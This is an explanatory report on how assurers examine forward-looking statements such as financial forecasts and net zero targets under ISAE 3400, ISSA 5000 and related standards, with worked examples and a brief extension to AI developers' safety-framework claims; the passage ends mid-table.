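# Assuring forward-looking sustainability information and AI developers' claims about future risk

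## What an assurer can establish about a statement about the future

An assurer is an independent person or firm that examines someone else's statement and reports a conclusion on it. The most familiar example is the audit of a company's accounts, which covers money the company has already earned and spent. Company reports now also contain a good deal of forward-looking information, which is information about events, conditions or actions that have not yet occurred or are still unfolding. Examples include emissions targets and transition plans, which set out the actions and resources a company intends to use to meet its climate targets. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has written two standards that deal with such statements. ISAE 3400 covers financial forecasts, and ISSA 5000 covers sustainability reports for reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December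 2026.

Suppose a company's annual report says "we will reach net zero by 2030", meaning that by then the company will remove or offset as much greenhouse gas as it emits. A reader may ask four questions about this statement. Does the company really have this target? Does the report describe the target honestly? Do the assumptions behind the target support it? Will the company meet it?

An assurer can establish fairly firmly that the target exists. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), the Malaysian edition of ISSA 5000, the assurer may read minutes of meetings and reports on operations to see whether management adopted the target and intends and is able to pursue the strategy behind it. The assurer can also establish whether the company describes the target honestly, by comparing its wording with published rules on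 which emissions count, which base year applies, and how far offsets may replace cuts.

An assurer can only partly verify the company's assumptions. The company may be assuming that its electricity supplier will close its coal plants in 2028 and that offsets will stay cheap. The assurer can ask where those assumptions came from, whether they agree with the ones in the company's own budget, and why management rejected the alternatives. This can reveal that an assumption has no support, but it cannot establish that the coal plants will close.

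No assurer today answers the question of whether the company will meet the target. ISSA 5000 does not require the assurer to gather evidence or reach a conclusion on it. The reason, given in ISAE 3400 in the IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022), is that evidence for assumptions about the future is itself speculative, so the auditor is "not in a position to express an opinion" on whether the results will come about. After 2030 the question becomes an ordinary one about past emissions. Carbon accounting uses "validation" for the advance review of assumptions and methods and "verification" for the later check of what happened.

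### Forecasts, targets and claims about AI

AI developers publish statements of the same form, mostly in safety frameworks, which set out how a developer intends to assess and reduce the severe risks from its most capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, 11 other companies have followed, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counts 12 developers and lists capability thresholds among the elements their policies share. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards, the technical and organisational measures meant to keep a model's risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now also provides for a safety roadmap and for risk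 reports with external review. Safety frameworks depend on claims about when a model will reach a dangerous capability and whether the developer's safeguards will still suffice.

Statements about the future commit their authors to different things. The examples below are illustrative, and the table includes estimates because reports often mix them with forecasts.

| Kind of statement | What it is | In climate reporting | In AI |
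|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | A measurement from incomplete knowledge, often of something that already exists | Last year's emissions from a company's suppliers | How much a current model helps novices with a dangerous task, judging from a small trial |
| Forecast | A statement built on what its authors expect to happen and to do | Next year's emissions from the plants the company expects to run | "We expect our next model to cross this capability threshold within a year" |
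| Projection | A what-if statement built wholly or partly on hypothetical assumptions | Emissions in 2040 if carbon prices triple | The date a model would cross the threshold if computing power for training grew tenfold |
| Target | A result the company intends to reach | Half of today's emissions by 2035 | Stronger security for model files by the end of next year |
| Plan | The actions and resources for getting there | New boilers at four sites, with a budget for each | Named research projects with staff and deadlines |

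ISAE 3400 distinguishes forecasts from projections. A forecast rests on best-estimate assumptions, which management expects to hold. A projection includes at least some hypothetical assumptions, which management adopts to show what would follow from them, whether or not it expects them to hold. One document can contain both, such as a one-year forecast with a five-year projection attached. A reader who mistakes the projection for a forecast will think the company has said it expects all the assumptions to hold. Transition plans need particular care because they read like promises. ISSA 5000 groups them with projections in its suggested caveat wording, which warns readers about hypothetical assumptions that management does not necessarily expect to come true.

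Targets differ in how much the company controls the outcome. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two goals on its roadmap, one of which was an internal report on improving safeguards by changing its data retention policies. Finishing a report is largely up to the company. Reaching net zero by 2030 also depends on suppliers, the power grid and the price of offsets. A forecast of when a model will become dangerous depends on research results that nobody has yet.

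ACCA, an international accountancy body, treats estimates as conceptually different from forward-looking information, but adds that assurers often test both with similar procedures. The overlap makes sense because an estimate of present harm from a warehouse fire may already depend on a guess about how the damage will develop.

### The parties, the criteria and the evidence

An assurance engagement needs three parties: someone who commissions the work (usually the company's management or board), the assurer, and the intended users (the people the assurer expects to rely on the report). Without all three, ISSA 5000 treats the work as something else, such as consulting. The assurer examines the company's forecast but does not write it, and management remains responsible for it throughout.

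Assurers from any profession can use ISSA 5000, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), provided they follow ethics rules, including rules on independence, and quality-management rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. But ISSA 5000 applies only to sustainability information. An AI developer's forecast of dangerous capabilities would probably fall under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for other assurance work, unless the developer reported it as a sustainability matter.

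An assurer's conclusions are relative to criteria, the published rules or benchmarks that a company uses to prepare its statement and the assurer uses to judge it. For example, one set of rules for "net zero" may cover only the emissions from a company's own chimneys and vehicles, while another may add its suppliers' emissions and those from customers' use of its products. The same company could meet the first set and fail the second. Criteria are presumed suitable if they come from law or from a recognised body that consults openly, as the International Sustainability Standards Board's disclosure standards do. When a company writes its own criteria, the assurer may have to examine them more closely, because management can bias them in the company's favour. AI developers largely write their own capability thresholds, so their claims may need this closer examination.

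Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more evidence may not make up for bad evidence. An assurer can check last year's fuel use against invoices and meter readings. For fuel use in 2030, the evidence may be a signed supply contract, an engineer's study and a board-approved budget. The assurer can test these documents, but they are evidence of the company's intentions and preparations, and only indirectly of how much fuel it will use.

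The assurer looks for material misstatement, which is an error, omission or misleading presentation that could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions. It can result from fraud or honest error. A company that overstates its base-year emissions makes its progress in every later year look greater than it is. A company that leaves out its heavy reliance on offsets may mislead readers even if every number it reports is correct. ISSA 5000 also directs the assurer to consider whether management's assumptions together indicate bias, even if each is reasonable by itself.

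A company that misses its 2030 target did not necessarily misstate its earlier report. It may have described its target and assumptions properly and then lost its main supplier of clean power. A company can also hit its target by luck after publishing a materially misleading account of how it would get there.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Reasonable assurance is the level of a financial audit, high but not absolute. The assurer states a positive conclusion: "In our opinion" the information "is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with" the named criteria. Limited assurance comes from narrower work, and the assurer says only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the information departs from the criteria in any material respect. For the net zero sentence, an assurer giving reasonable assurance offers an opinion that the company prepared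 and disclosed its target as the rules require, while one giving limited assurance reports finding no sign that it had not. Neither conclusion includes a view on emissions in 2030.

A limited engagement can involve much less work. The assurer may rely mainly on questioning staff and comparing figures that should move together, while visiting fewer sites and testing fewer items. But if something suggests that the information may be materially misstated, the assurer must investigate further until it can determine whether it is. If it cannot get the evidence it needs, it must reflect that in its report or withdraw.

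Limited assurance can also range from just below reasonable assurance down to just above the minimum in ISSA 5000, which is to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Two companies with the same limited assurance conclusion may therefore have received very different amounts of scrutiny. To see how much work was done, a reader has to consult the summary that the assurer must include in a limited assurance report.

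The level of assurance needed depends partly on the harm a wrong conclusion would do. ISSA 5000 allows for cases where the consequences for users are so serious that only a reasonable assurance engagement would be meaningful. A claim that safeguards will contain a catastrophic risk looks like such a case. But strong evidence for such a claim is hard to get, so an assurer may struggle to provide reasonable assurance even though users need it.

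In much of the world, sustainability reports get limited assurance, the lower level. In early 2025 the IAASB's staff wrote that most jurisdictions that required assurance, or were moving towards requiring it, were starting with limited assurance and planned to move to the higher level later. The EU has since dropped that later step. Under its Omnibus I simplification package large companies need only limited assurance, and on 12 November 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on draft standards for limited assurance, as Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026) reports.

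### When an assurer may accept the work

Some statements cannot be assured at either level, and the assurer must identify them before accepting the engagement. Management must have a reasonable basis for what it publishes, and the engagement must meet four further preconditions.

- **A subject the assurer can evaluate consistently.** Tonnes of carbon dioxide qualify. "Climate leadership" does not, at least until someone defines it.
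- **Suitable criteria that readers can see.** Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable here means that different assurers in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Readers need access because a conclusion that a target follows the rules is of little use to someone who cannot find out what the rules are.
- **Obtainable evidence.** The records must exist and the assurer must be able to reach them. Suppliers outside the company's control are a common difficulty in climate reporting. In AI the corresponding difficulty would be access to unreleased models and internal test results.
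- **A rational purpose.** The engagement has to offer a meaningful level of assurance, cover a sensible scope, and be useful to its readers without misleading them. A company that seeks assurance on its good news and leaves out the targets it missed may fail here. An assurer may also wonder why a company publishes a projection that it never uses in its own decisions.

Under ISSA 5000, a subject or set of criteria that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, and the need for access to evidence is the same at both levels. If any of these conditions is not met and management cannot fix the problem, the assurer must decline to do the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Even then, the assurer may not claim to have followed the standard.

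An assurer should turn down a developer's claim that "our safeguards will remain adequate", because it gives no measure of adequacy and no end date. The developer could restate it as a claim an assurer can examine, for example that the safeguards will meet a published set of tests until next June, for models up to a stated level of capability and under stated assumptions about attackers. People could still dispute whether the tests capture the danger, which is a question about the suitability of the criteria.

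### The expectation gap

Readers may miss these distinctions and take an assurance report on a net zero target as an independent firm's word that the company will meet it. ACCA defines the expectation gap as the difference between what users often believe assurance can deliver and what it is designed to provide under professional standards. It expects the gap to be especially wide for forward-looking information, which rests on less observable data than a set of accounts. Its head of audit and assurance, Antonis Diolas, says such assurance applies to preparation and disclosure, "not to whether future outcomes will ultimately be achieved".

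ACCA makes the assurer responsible for being open about this, and the standards supply some wording. For a forecast, the assurer can warn that actual results are likely to differ because expected events often do not occur, and that the difference could be material. ISSA 5000 also acknowledges that a pass-or-fail conclusion may not convey the complexities of the work, and lets the assurer add findings and explanations in a longer report. The longer report is probably the better remedy, because the standard warning applies equally to careful and reckless forecasts and so cannot help a reader tell them apart.

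## A financial forecast examined under ISAE 3400

The forward-looking information that ISAE 3400 covers is fairly easy to check. It consists of forecasts and projections expressed in money and prepared under the same accounting rules as the company's past accounts. Companies put such figures in annual reports, loan applications and prospectuses (documents offering shares to investors). The *Guide for Registered Auditors* (2015) from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, explains how accountants should apply the standard to listed property companies' profit forecasts and to their schedules of vacancies and expiring leases.

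ISAE 3400 does not apply to forward-looking information expressed in general or narrative terms, such as a chief executive's remarks on the year ahead, although the IAASB notes that many of the same procedures may be suitable for examining it. ISSA 5000 does cover narrative targets and plans, and treats them differently.

### What the assurer needs evidence for

Under ISAE 3400 the assurer has to gather sufficient appropriate evidence on four matters:

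- Management's best-estimate assumptions are not unreasonable, and any hypothetical assumptions fit the purpose of the document.
- Management has worked out the figures properly from those assumptions.
- The document presents the figures properly and discloses every material assumption, marking each one as best-estimate or hypothetical.
- The figures follow appropriate accounting principles and are consistent with the company's past accounts.

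"Not unreasonable" is a modest test. One company may assume that its market will grow by 2% next year, and a competitor may assume 4%. Both assumptions can pass, although at most one can be right.

The assurer does not give an opinion on whether the company will earn the forecast profit, because the evidence is too speculative. The only evidence for next year's sales may be a letter from a customer saying it plans to order again, and the customer can change its mind or go out of business.

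The same difficulty weakens what the assurer can conclude about the assumptions. The IAASB reasons that the evidence may not satisfy an assurer enough to give a positive opinion on them, so assurers normally give only "moderate" assurance, which is roughly what newer standards call limited assurance. But the standard allows an assurer who judges the evidence good enough to give a positive opinion on the assumptions too. A company whose only income is rent from a reliable tenant on a long lease would probably be a good candidate. Because this depends on the assurer's judgement, two assurers with the same file could reasonably disagree about whether to give a positive opinion.

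### Whether to accept the work, and how far ahead to look

Before accepting the work, the assurer considers what the information is for, how widely it will circulate, what kind of assumptions it contains and what period it covers. The assurer must refuse or withdraw from the work if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic or if the information will be inappropriate for its intended use. For example, a five-year what-if projection may help a board choose between two factory sites but be unsuitable for people deciding whether to buy shares.

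The assurer then has to learn enough about the business to judge whether management has identified all the significant assumptions. This includes looking at who prepares the forecasts, what methods and controls they use, and how accurate their earlier forecasts were. The reasons for past errors matter as much as their size. A company that missed last year's forecast by 30% because of a fire may still be forecasting well, while one that has overestimated demand by 10% in each of the past five years is likely to have done so again. A start-up has no such record, and the assurer has to consider how that affects the examination.

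The forecast may cover only the period for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions. That period has no fixed limit. A company launching a new product may be able to forecast only a short period, divided into weeks or months, while the owner of a building let on a long lease may be able to forecast much further ahead.

South African data suggest that forecasts can lose accuracy quickly as they look further ahead. Levinson (2011), in *An Analysis of the Accuracy and Determinants of Earnings Forecasts*, studied 67 companies that joined the AltX, a Johannesburg exchange for small and young companies, between 2003 and 2009. The exchange generally required two years of forecast earnings. The average error, regardless of direction, was 43.4% for the first year and 103% for the second. On average, the companies underestimated their first-year earnings by 6.61% and overestimated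 their second-year earnings by 33.6%. The exchange required companies to have their forecasts audited or to attach a cautionary text, so these figures do not isolate the effect of assurance. Levinson also lists a dozen studies from elsewhere in which forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and several that found no such relationship.

### Testing the assumptions

For best-estimate assumptions, the assurer examines the source and reliability of the supporting evidence, some of which should come from outside the company. The assurer also compares the assumptions with the company's history and checks whether the company can carry out the plans behind them. A hotel that assumes 80% occupancy next year might support this with its advance bookings and a tourism agency's forecast. If the hotel has never filled more than 65% of its rooms, the assurer will ask what has changed.

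Hypothetical assumptions, by contrast, only have to be consistent with the purpose of the projection and not clearly unrealistic. The assurer does not need evidence that they will come true, since management may not expect them to. But the assurer must also consider whether management has accounted for all the significant consequences of the hypothesis. If management assumes that the company opens ten new shops, the projection also has to include their staff, rent and stock. This is probably the most useful test in the standard, because it lets the assurer find serious errors in a projection without judging how likely the projection is to come true.

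The assurer also recalculates the figures and checks that they are consistent with each other. For example, a forecast should not use one interest rate to calculate loan costs and an incompatible one elsewhere, or include June shipments from a warehouse that the company plans to close in March.

The auditor should focus on the assumptions where a small change has a large effect on the result. Suppose a company forecasts sales of 50 million and a profit of 1 million. If its prices turn out 1% lower than assumed and nothing else changes, its profit falls by half, to 500,000. The price assumption therefore needs much stronger evidence than, say, the assumed cost of office supplies. If a material assumption is highly uncertain, the company has to disclose the uncertainty and how much it could change the result.

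When a company publishes a range instead of a single figure, the assurer has to check that management did not choose the range in a biased or misleading way. A forecast profit of "2 to 10 million" would mislead readers if management privately thought anything above 4 million was very unlikely. Management must also state in writing what the information is for, confirm that it includes all the significant assumptions, and accept responsibility for it.

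### The split report

The assurer's report gives two conclusions at different levels of assurance, followed by a warning.

The assurer gives negative assurance on the assumptions, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that they fail to provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. The assurer also gives a positive opinion that management has properly prepared the figures from those assumptions and presented them under the relevant accounting rules. The report ends with the standard warning that actual results are likely to differ.

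The split matches the available evidence, because an assurer can recalculate a forecast and be almost certain whether the sums are right, but cannot be nearly as sure about next year's demand. It can confuse readers, though, because the report's strongest conclusion covers the least doubtful part of the forecast. A company whose assumptions are weak but defensible can still receive a fully positive opinion on its arithmetic if the sums are correct. A similar split might suit AI developers' claims about future risk, where the assumptions are also much harder to check than the reasoning from them.

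In a report on a projection, the assurer must also state the projection's purpose and caution that it may not be appropriate for any other. The conclusion that the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the projection is conditional on the hypothetical events occurring. The assurer also gives a stronger warning than for a forecast, that results are likely to differ even if those events occur.

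When the assurer cannot give this standard report, ISAE 3400 allows it to approve the information except for a stated problem (a qualified opinion), reject the information (an adverse opinion), state that it cannot give an opinion (a disclaimer), or withdraw from the work.

The assurer gives a qualified or adverse opinion if the forecast's presentation or disclosure is poor, for example if the company does not explain the effect of changing an assumption to which the forecast is highly sensitive. If one or more significant assumptions fail to provide a reasonable basis for the figures, the assurer must give an adverse opinion or withdraw. If the assurer cannot carry out a necessary procedure, it must either withdraw or disclaim an opinion and describe what was missing.

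### An invented example: sales beyond the plant's capacity

In this invented example, a maker of garden pumps wants a bank loan to pay for an advertising campaign. It prepares a projection for the bank on the hypothetical assumption that the campaign raises sales to 120,000 pumps a year. It earns 10 euros on each pump after all costs, so it projects a profit of 120,000 × 10 = 1,200,000 euros.

The assurer does not have to establish that the company will sell 120,000 pumps, because the projection is meant to show the bank what would happen if the campaign worked, and the figure is not clearly unrealistic. The multiplication is correct. But the assurer visits the plant and learns that it can make only 100,000 pumps a year.

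The company could buy the other 20,000 pumps from a subcontractor, but it would earn only 2 euros on each. Its profit would then be:

(100,000 × 10) + (20,000 × 2) = 1,000,000 + 40,000 = 1,040,000 euros

The original projection overstates profit by 160,000 euros, or about 15% of the corrected figure. This error is material to the bank because, if the company owed it 1.1 million euros a year, the originally projected profit would cover the payments but the corrected profit would not.

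The company could also expand its plant. Making the extra pumps itself would bring in 160,000 euros a year more than subcontracting, before the cost of the expansion. If it did this, the projection would have to include that cost and could not show the extra pumps until the new capacity was ready.

What the assurer must report depends on what management does next:

| What management does | What the assurer does |
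|---|---|
| Projects 1,040,000 and discloses the subcontracting and how far profit depends on its price | Gives the standard split report |
| Projects 1,040,000 but does not disclose that the result is highly sensitive to the subcontractor's price | Gives a qualified or adverse opinion, or withdraws |
| Projects 1,040,000 but prevents the assurer from checking the subcontractor's price | Disclaims an opinion, or withdraws |
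| Keeps the projection at 1,200,000 | Gives an adverse opinion, or withdraws |

If management makes the correction, the assurer must identify the projection in the report, state that management is responsible for it and prepared it for the bank's loan decision, and warn that it may not suit other purposes. The assurer reports having found nothing to suggest that the assumptions fail to provide a reasonable basis for the projection, assuming that the company sells 120,000 pumps. The assurer also gives a positive opinion that management properly prepared the figure of 1,040,000 from those assumptions, and warns that actual profit is likely to differ from it even if sales reach 120,000.

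If the campaign then fails and the company sells only 90,000 pumps, earning 900,000 euros, the assurer's report was still correct.

If management called the document a forecast, the figure of 120,000 pumps would be a best-estimate assumption, and the assurer would need evidence for it, such as past sales, orders and the results of earlier campaigns. Without reasonable support for that assumption, even the corrected profit of 1,040,000 would be unacceptable.

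### Different rules in the United States and Australia

American assurers routinely give a positive opinion on the assumptions. They follow AT 301, *Financial Forecasts and Projections*, a standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. In the standard's model report, the assurer gives an opinion that the assumptions "provide a reasonable basis for management's forecast". The assurer also warns that actual results will usually differ from the forecast, and so, as under ISAE 3400, does not promise the result.

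American assurers can be more positive about forecasts, even though they face the same uncertain future. Part of the explanation may be how AT 301 treats materiality. The assurer judges it in light of the range within which the information could reasonably fall, and users should not expect a forecast to be as precise as past accounts. If the standard of precision is lower, the assurer needs less evidence to conclude that a forecast meets it. The positive opinion is also about the support for the assumptions, which exists today and can be examined by the assurer.

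Australia has taken the opposite approach in ASAE 3450, *Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2012), written by its Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB). The 2012 version applied to financial periods beginning before 15 December 2022. It allowed only limited assurance on the assumptions, even when the evidence was unusually good. Assurers could also give limited assurance on whether the forecast as a whole was reasonable.

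| Standard | Conclusion on the assumptions | Conclusion on the preparation |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3400 | Normally negative; positive if the assurer judges the evidence good enough | Positive |
| AT 301 (United States) | Positive | Positive |
| ASAE 3450 (Australia, 2012 version) | Limited assurance only | Limited or reasonable assurance |

The same forecast, supported by the same evidence, could therefore get a positive opinion on its assumptions in the United States and only a negatively worded conclusion in Australia. An investor comparing the two reports should not take the American wording as a sign of a better forecast.

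The PCAOB's AT 301 is stricter about who may see a projection than ISAE 3400, which relies more on cautions to the reader. AT 301 treats only forecasts as suitable for general use because members of the public, unlike a bank negotiating a loan, cannot question management about a projection's hypothetical assumptions. An assurer should therefore not agree to be named alongside a projection that will go to the public, unless the projection supplements a forecast. The pump maker's projection would be acceptable because it is for the bank, but the assurer's report would have to restrict its use to the company and the bank.

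The American standard also explains why an assurer should not approve a forecast "except for" one unreasonable assumption. The figures in a forecast depend on each other. If sales are wrong, purchases, tax and borrowing are probably wrong too, so readers could not easily work out which figures they could still rely on.

The model adverse opinion in AT 301 concerns a company that assumes its federal defence contracts will continue at their current level. The contracts are about to expire, there are no negotiations for new ones, and the government has already hired another supplier. In the model disclaimer, 23% of forecast net income comes from the company's stake in another business. That business has not prepared a forecast, so the assurer cannot find suitable support for the figure. The report has to make clear whether the assurer has good evidence against an assumption, as in the defence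 case, or too little evidence either way, as in the disclaimer.

### How readers understand the wording

The split report only works if readers notice that its two conclusions differ. *Assurance provided by auditors' reports on prospective financial information* (Schelluch and Gay, 2006) compared the beliefs of auditors, users and preparers of forecasts. Participants could tell positive from negative assurance, but the shareholders' responses suggested that negative assurance on assumptions might confuse users and not provide what market participants want.

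Their study also found an expectation gap in an unusual direction. Auditors considered forecasts more reliable than users or preparers did, and believed they had more responsibility for the forecasts than the other groups thought they had. This suggests that assurers don't always understand the limits of a forecast, and that readers don't always expect too much of one.

*Managing Expectations* (2025), a later experiment, found the more familiar kind of gap between MBA students, who stood in for non-professional investors, and experienced auditors. The students distinguished limited from reasonable assurance but adjusted their confidence less than the auditors did. The gap was especially large for limited assurance. The experiment used sustainability information, so the results may not carry over fully to profit forecasts. Together, the two studies suggest that readers see the difference in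 wording but have trouble deciding how much less to rely on the weaker conclusion.

### Whether assurance improves forecasts

The most direct evidence comes from Canada. Until 1989, accountants reviewed the earnings forecasts in the prospectuses of companies going public. A regulation that year required a full audit instead. McConomy (1998), in *Bias and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts*, compared forecasts made under the two systems. This comparison comes close to testing the effect of moving from limited to reasonable assurance.

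The audited forecasts had significantly less optimistic bias. They were also more accurate, but that difference was only marginally significant, so chance remains a plausible explanation. Bias and accuracy are different. If one company earns 50% more than it forecast and another earns 50% less, their average bias is zero, but both forecasts are very inaccurate.

The result fits what assurers can do. Managers who are selling shares gain from an optimistic forecast, and an assurer can challenge an assumption that has no support. An assurer who discovers the missing capacity in the pump factory removes this kind of optimism. But assurers have no special ability to foresee a recession or a new competitor, and such events cause large errors even in careful forecasts.

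McConomy's study compares two levels of assurance but includes no forecasts without assurance, so it cannot show how much either level improves on having none. It also compares forecasts from different years, so something other than the audit rule may have changed them.

Clarkson (2000), in *Auditor Quality and the Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts*, studied the same change using one-year earnings forecasts by companies joining the Toronto Stock Exchange. He tested whether forecast accuracy was related to the choice of accounting firm. Under the review system, he found no significant relationship between the accounting firm's quality and forecast accuracy after controlling for business risk. Under the audit system, clients of the six largest accounting firms made smaller forecast errors than clients of other firms. The difference between the two systems was statistically significant.

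This supports the idea that the deeper examination was more than a formality, since otherwise the choice of auditor would probably not have started to matter when the audits became compulsory. But companies choose their auditors, and the ones that choose large firms may differ in other ways. Lee, Stokes and colleagues found in *The association between audit quality, accounting disclosures and firm-specific risk* that companies in Australia that volunteered a forecast when first selling shares were more likely to use a high-quality auditor. A company that is confident in its forecast may both publish it and hire a well-known firm to examine it.

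The raw Canadian figures look much more dramatic than these conclusions. Levinson reports that the average absolute error in Clarkson's sample was 89.3% of forecast earnings for 1984–1987 and 23.1% for 1992–1995. These figures don't show that the audit rule caused the whole fall of 66 percentage points, because the economy was different in the two periods and a few extreme misses can dominate an average. In one Australian study that Levinson cites, the average bias was −999.4% while the median was −42%.

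Changes other than assurance can produce a similar improvement in forecasts. *The impact of IFRS adoption on IPO management earnings forecasts in Australia* (Georgakopoulos, Gounopoulos and colleagues, 2022), another Australian study, did not test assurance. It examined 229 forecasts from prospectuses issued between 2001 and 2009 and found that forecast errors were 26.7% lower on average after Australia adopted international accounting standards in 2005. The new standards may not explain the reduction, because Georgakopoulos and colleagues describe how Australia also strengthened enforcement against misleading prospectuses from 2004.

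Studies from other countries do not show a consistent benefit from using a large accounting firm. In Levinson's review, four studies link the largest firms with more accurate forecasts, two with less accurate ones, and nine find no clear relationship. These studies cover different countries, periods and levels of assurance, so they are weaker evidence than the Canadian comparison, but they are still a reason not to generalise from it too confidently.

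Requiring assurance may also matter less if enforcement is weak. In Taiwan, a company's own accountant must review management's forecasts, but *Non-audit services and bias and accuracy of voluntary earnings forecasts* describes these reviews as less stringently enforced than financial audits. Levinson cites a study in which 66.9% of Taiwanese forecasts were optimistic. Without a comparison group, this figure does not show whether the reviews reduced optimism.

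A more basic problem with judging forecasts by their errors is that managers can reduce the error by changing the reported result. *Forecasts in IPO Prospectuses* (Cormier, Lapointe-Antunes and McConomy, 2014) found that Canadian companies going public used accruals to meet their forecasts. Accruals are accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment, and many depend on management's estimates. For example, a company slightly short of its forecast profit can lower its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay.

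Stricter audits of the accounts can limit this, but they may also affect the forecasts. Chi and Ziebart (2017), in *Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts*, found that clients of the five largest accounting firms published less precise forecasts, with larger errors and a downward bias. They studied who audited the company's accounts, not whether anyone gave assurance on the forecast. One possible explanation is that managers who cannot easily adjust reported profit protect themselves by forecasting low. A company with a strict auditor may then look like a worse forecaster than one that adjusts its accounts to match its forecasts.

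## A net zero target assured under ISSA 5000

Climate targets usually come with a written account of how the company will change its factories, vehicles and electricity supply. ISSA 5000, unlike ISAE 3400, covers this account as well as the numbers. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), the board issued the standard in November 2024 for reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though assurers may apply it earlier. The first period is 2027 for a company that reports by calendar year, and the year to June 2028 for one whose year ends on 30 June.

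ACCA says practical experience with the standard is still limited, so it worked with CA ANZ, the accountancy body for Australia and New Zealand, on a fictional example, *A case study* (2026). In it, an assurance firm examines the net zero target of a company called ABC plc. The procedures are illustrations, not minimum requirements, and the case ends before the firm reaches a conclusion.

### ABC plc's target

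ABC is a multinational that makes hygiene, nutrition and home products. In its report for the year ended 30 June 2024, it commits to eliminating its Scope 1 and Scope 2 greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own boilers, vehicles and processes. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity, heating, cooling and steam that the company buys. ABC measures progress from 2016, when it emitted 2.10 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. The report supports the target with a pathway of falling emissions and a description of planned actions, which include buying renewable electricity, using less energy and replacing fuel-burning equipment with electric equipment.

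The case gives no yearly figures for the pathway, but a straight line makes a useful yardstick. This arithmetic is an addition to the case:

2.10 ÷ 14 years = 0.15 Mt to cut each year

2.10 − (8 × 0.15) = 0.90 Mt left in 2024

ABC's emissions do not have to fall in a straight line. It might make quick progress by changing electricity suppliers and then need years to replace its boilers. But if its emissions in 2024 are well above 0.90 Mt, it has to explain why the cuts will speed up.

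Whether ABC's emissions are above 0.90 Mt depends heavily on how it counts the emissions from its electricity. ACCA and CA ANZ give two figures for its Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local power grid and gives 1.25 Mt. The market-based method uses the emissions of the suppliers and contracts ABC has chosen and gives only 0.20 Mt, because ABC gets 80% of its electricity from renewable sources. Scope 2 emissions alone are 0.35 Mt above the straight line under the location-based method. Under the market-based method, ABC could emit another 0.70 Mt under Scope 1 and still be on the line.

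Either method can be legitimate, but ABC has to use the same one throughout. If it compared a location-based figure for 2016 with a market-based figure for 2024, much of its apparent progress would come from the change of method. The case does not specify which method produced the 2.10 Mt figure, so a real assurer would have to find out.

The case describes the target using both "net zero", which usually allows offsets, and "eliminate all", which does not. The assurer also has to check that readers can tell which one ABC means.

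### The work required at each level

Paragraph 146L of ISSA 5000 sets the required work on forward-looking information for limited assurance, and paragraph 146R sets it for reasonable assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) prints them side by side. In shortened form they are:

| | Limited assurance (146L) | Reasonable assurance (146R) |
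|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Evaluate whether management applied them appropriately | The same |
| Methods and changes | Evaluate whether the methods are appropriate and consistently applied, and whether any changes are appropriate | Covered by the testing below |
| Further work | Consider whether other procedures are necessary | Do at least one of these: test how management developed the information, including its method, assumptions and data; develop an independent estimate or range; obtain evidence from events up to the date of the assurance report |

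Only paragraph 146R explicitly requires the assurer to evaluate assumptions. Paragraph 146L does not mention them, though an assurer giving limited assurance may decide to test them, and ACCA and CA ANZ's fictional firm does ask about them. The difference is large for a target that depends almost entirely on assumptions.

Reasonable assurance also requires a more detailed risk assessment. For limited assurance, the assurer assesses the risk that a disclosure as a whole, such as the net zero target, is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, it assesses the risk of particular kinds of error in that disclosure, such as missing emissions, inaccurate figures or misleading presentation. Management's answers to the assurer's questions are not normally enough evidence for reasonable assurance.

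For forecasts and projections, paragraphs A242 to A244 describe much the same evidence as ISAE 3400. For a target, the assurer may concentrate on whether it exists, whether management intends and is able to pursue it, and whether there is a reasonable basis for it. Paragraph A453R adds that the assurer may consider whether the information is clearly unrealistic. Under paragraph A452, the assurer does not have to judge whether the company will meet the target.

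The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2024), which its staff wrote, gives some of the reasons. The board held that management has to apply the criteria properly and choose appropriate methods, assumptions and data however uncertain the subject is. An assurer can therefore test this work even when nobody can know the outcome. The board received 143 responses to its 2023 draft. Most respondents supported its approach to forward-looking information but wanted more explanation and examples. The board then added the text of paragraph A452 and guidance on how an assurer can develop its own range.

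The staff record this addition without arguing for it. One reason, given in paragraph A242, is that an assurer cannot determine whether a forecast result will be achieved. That is true, but it does not prevent the assurer from forming a view on how likely the result is. A target may have only a small chance of success without being clearly unrealistic, and ISSA 5000 does not require the assurer to tell readers which targets these are.

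### The risks in ABC's target

ACCA and CA ANZ identify seven risks of material misstatement in the target. An assurer giving reasonable assurance carries out the procedures in both columns.

| Risk | Limited assurance | Added for reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assumptions | Ask management about them; check that the report identifies them; consider whether they fit ABC's operations and record | Review the analyses and models behind them; compare them with known constraints; develop an independent expectation or range |
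| Unsuitable or inconsistent method | Check that readers can follow it, that ABC uses it across the whole company and that it explains any changes | Recalculate parts of the pathway; test the reasons for changes |
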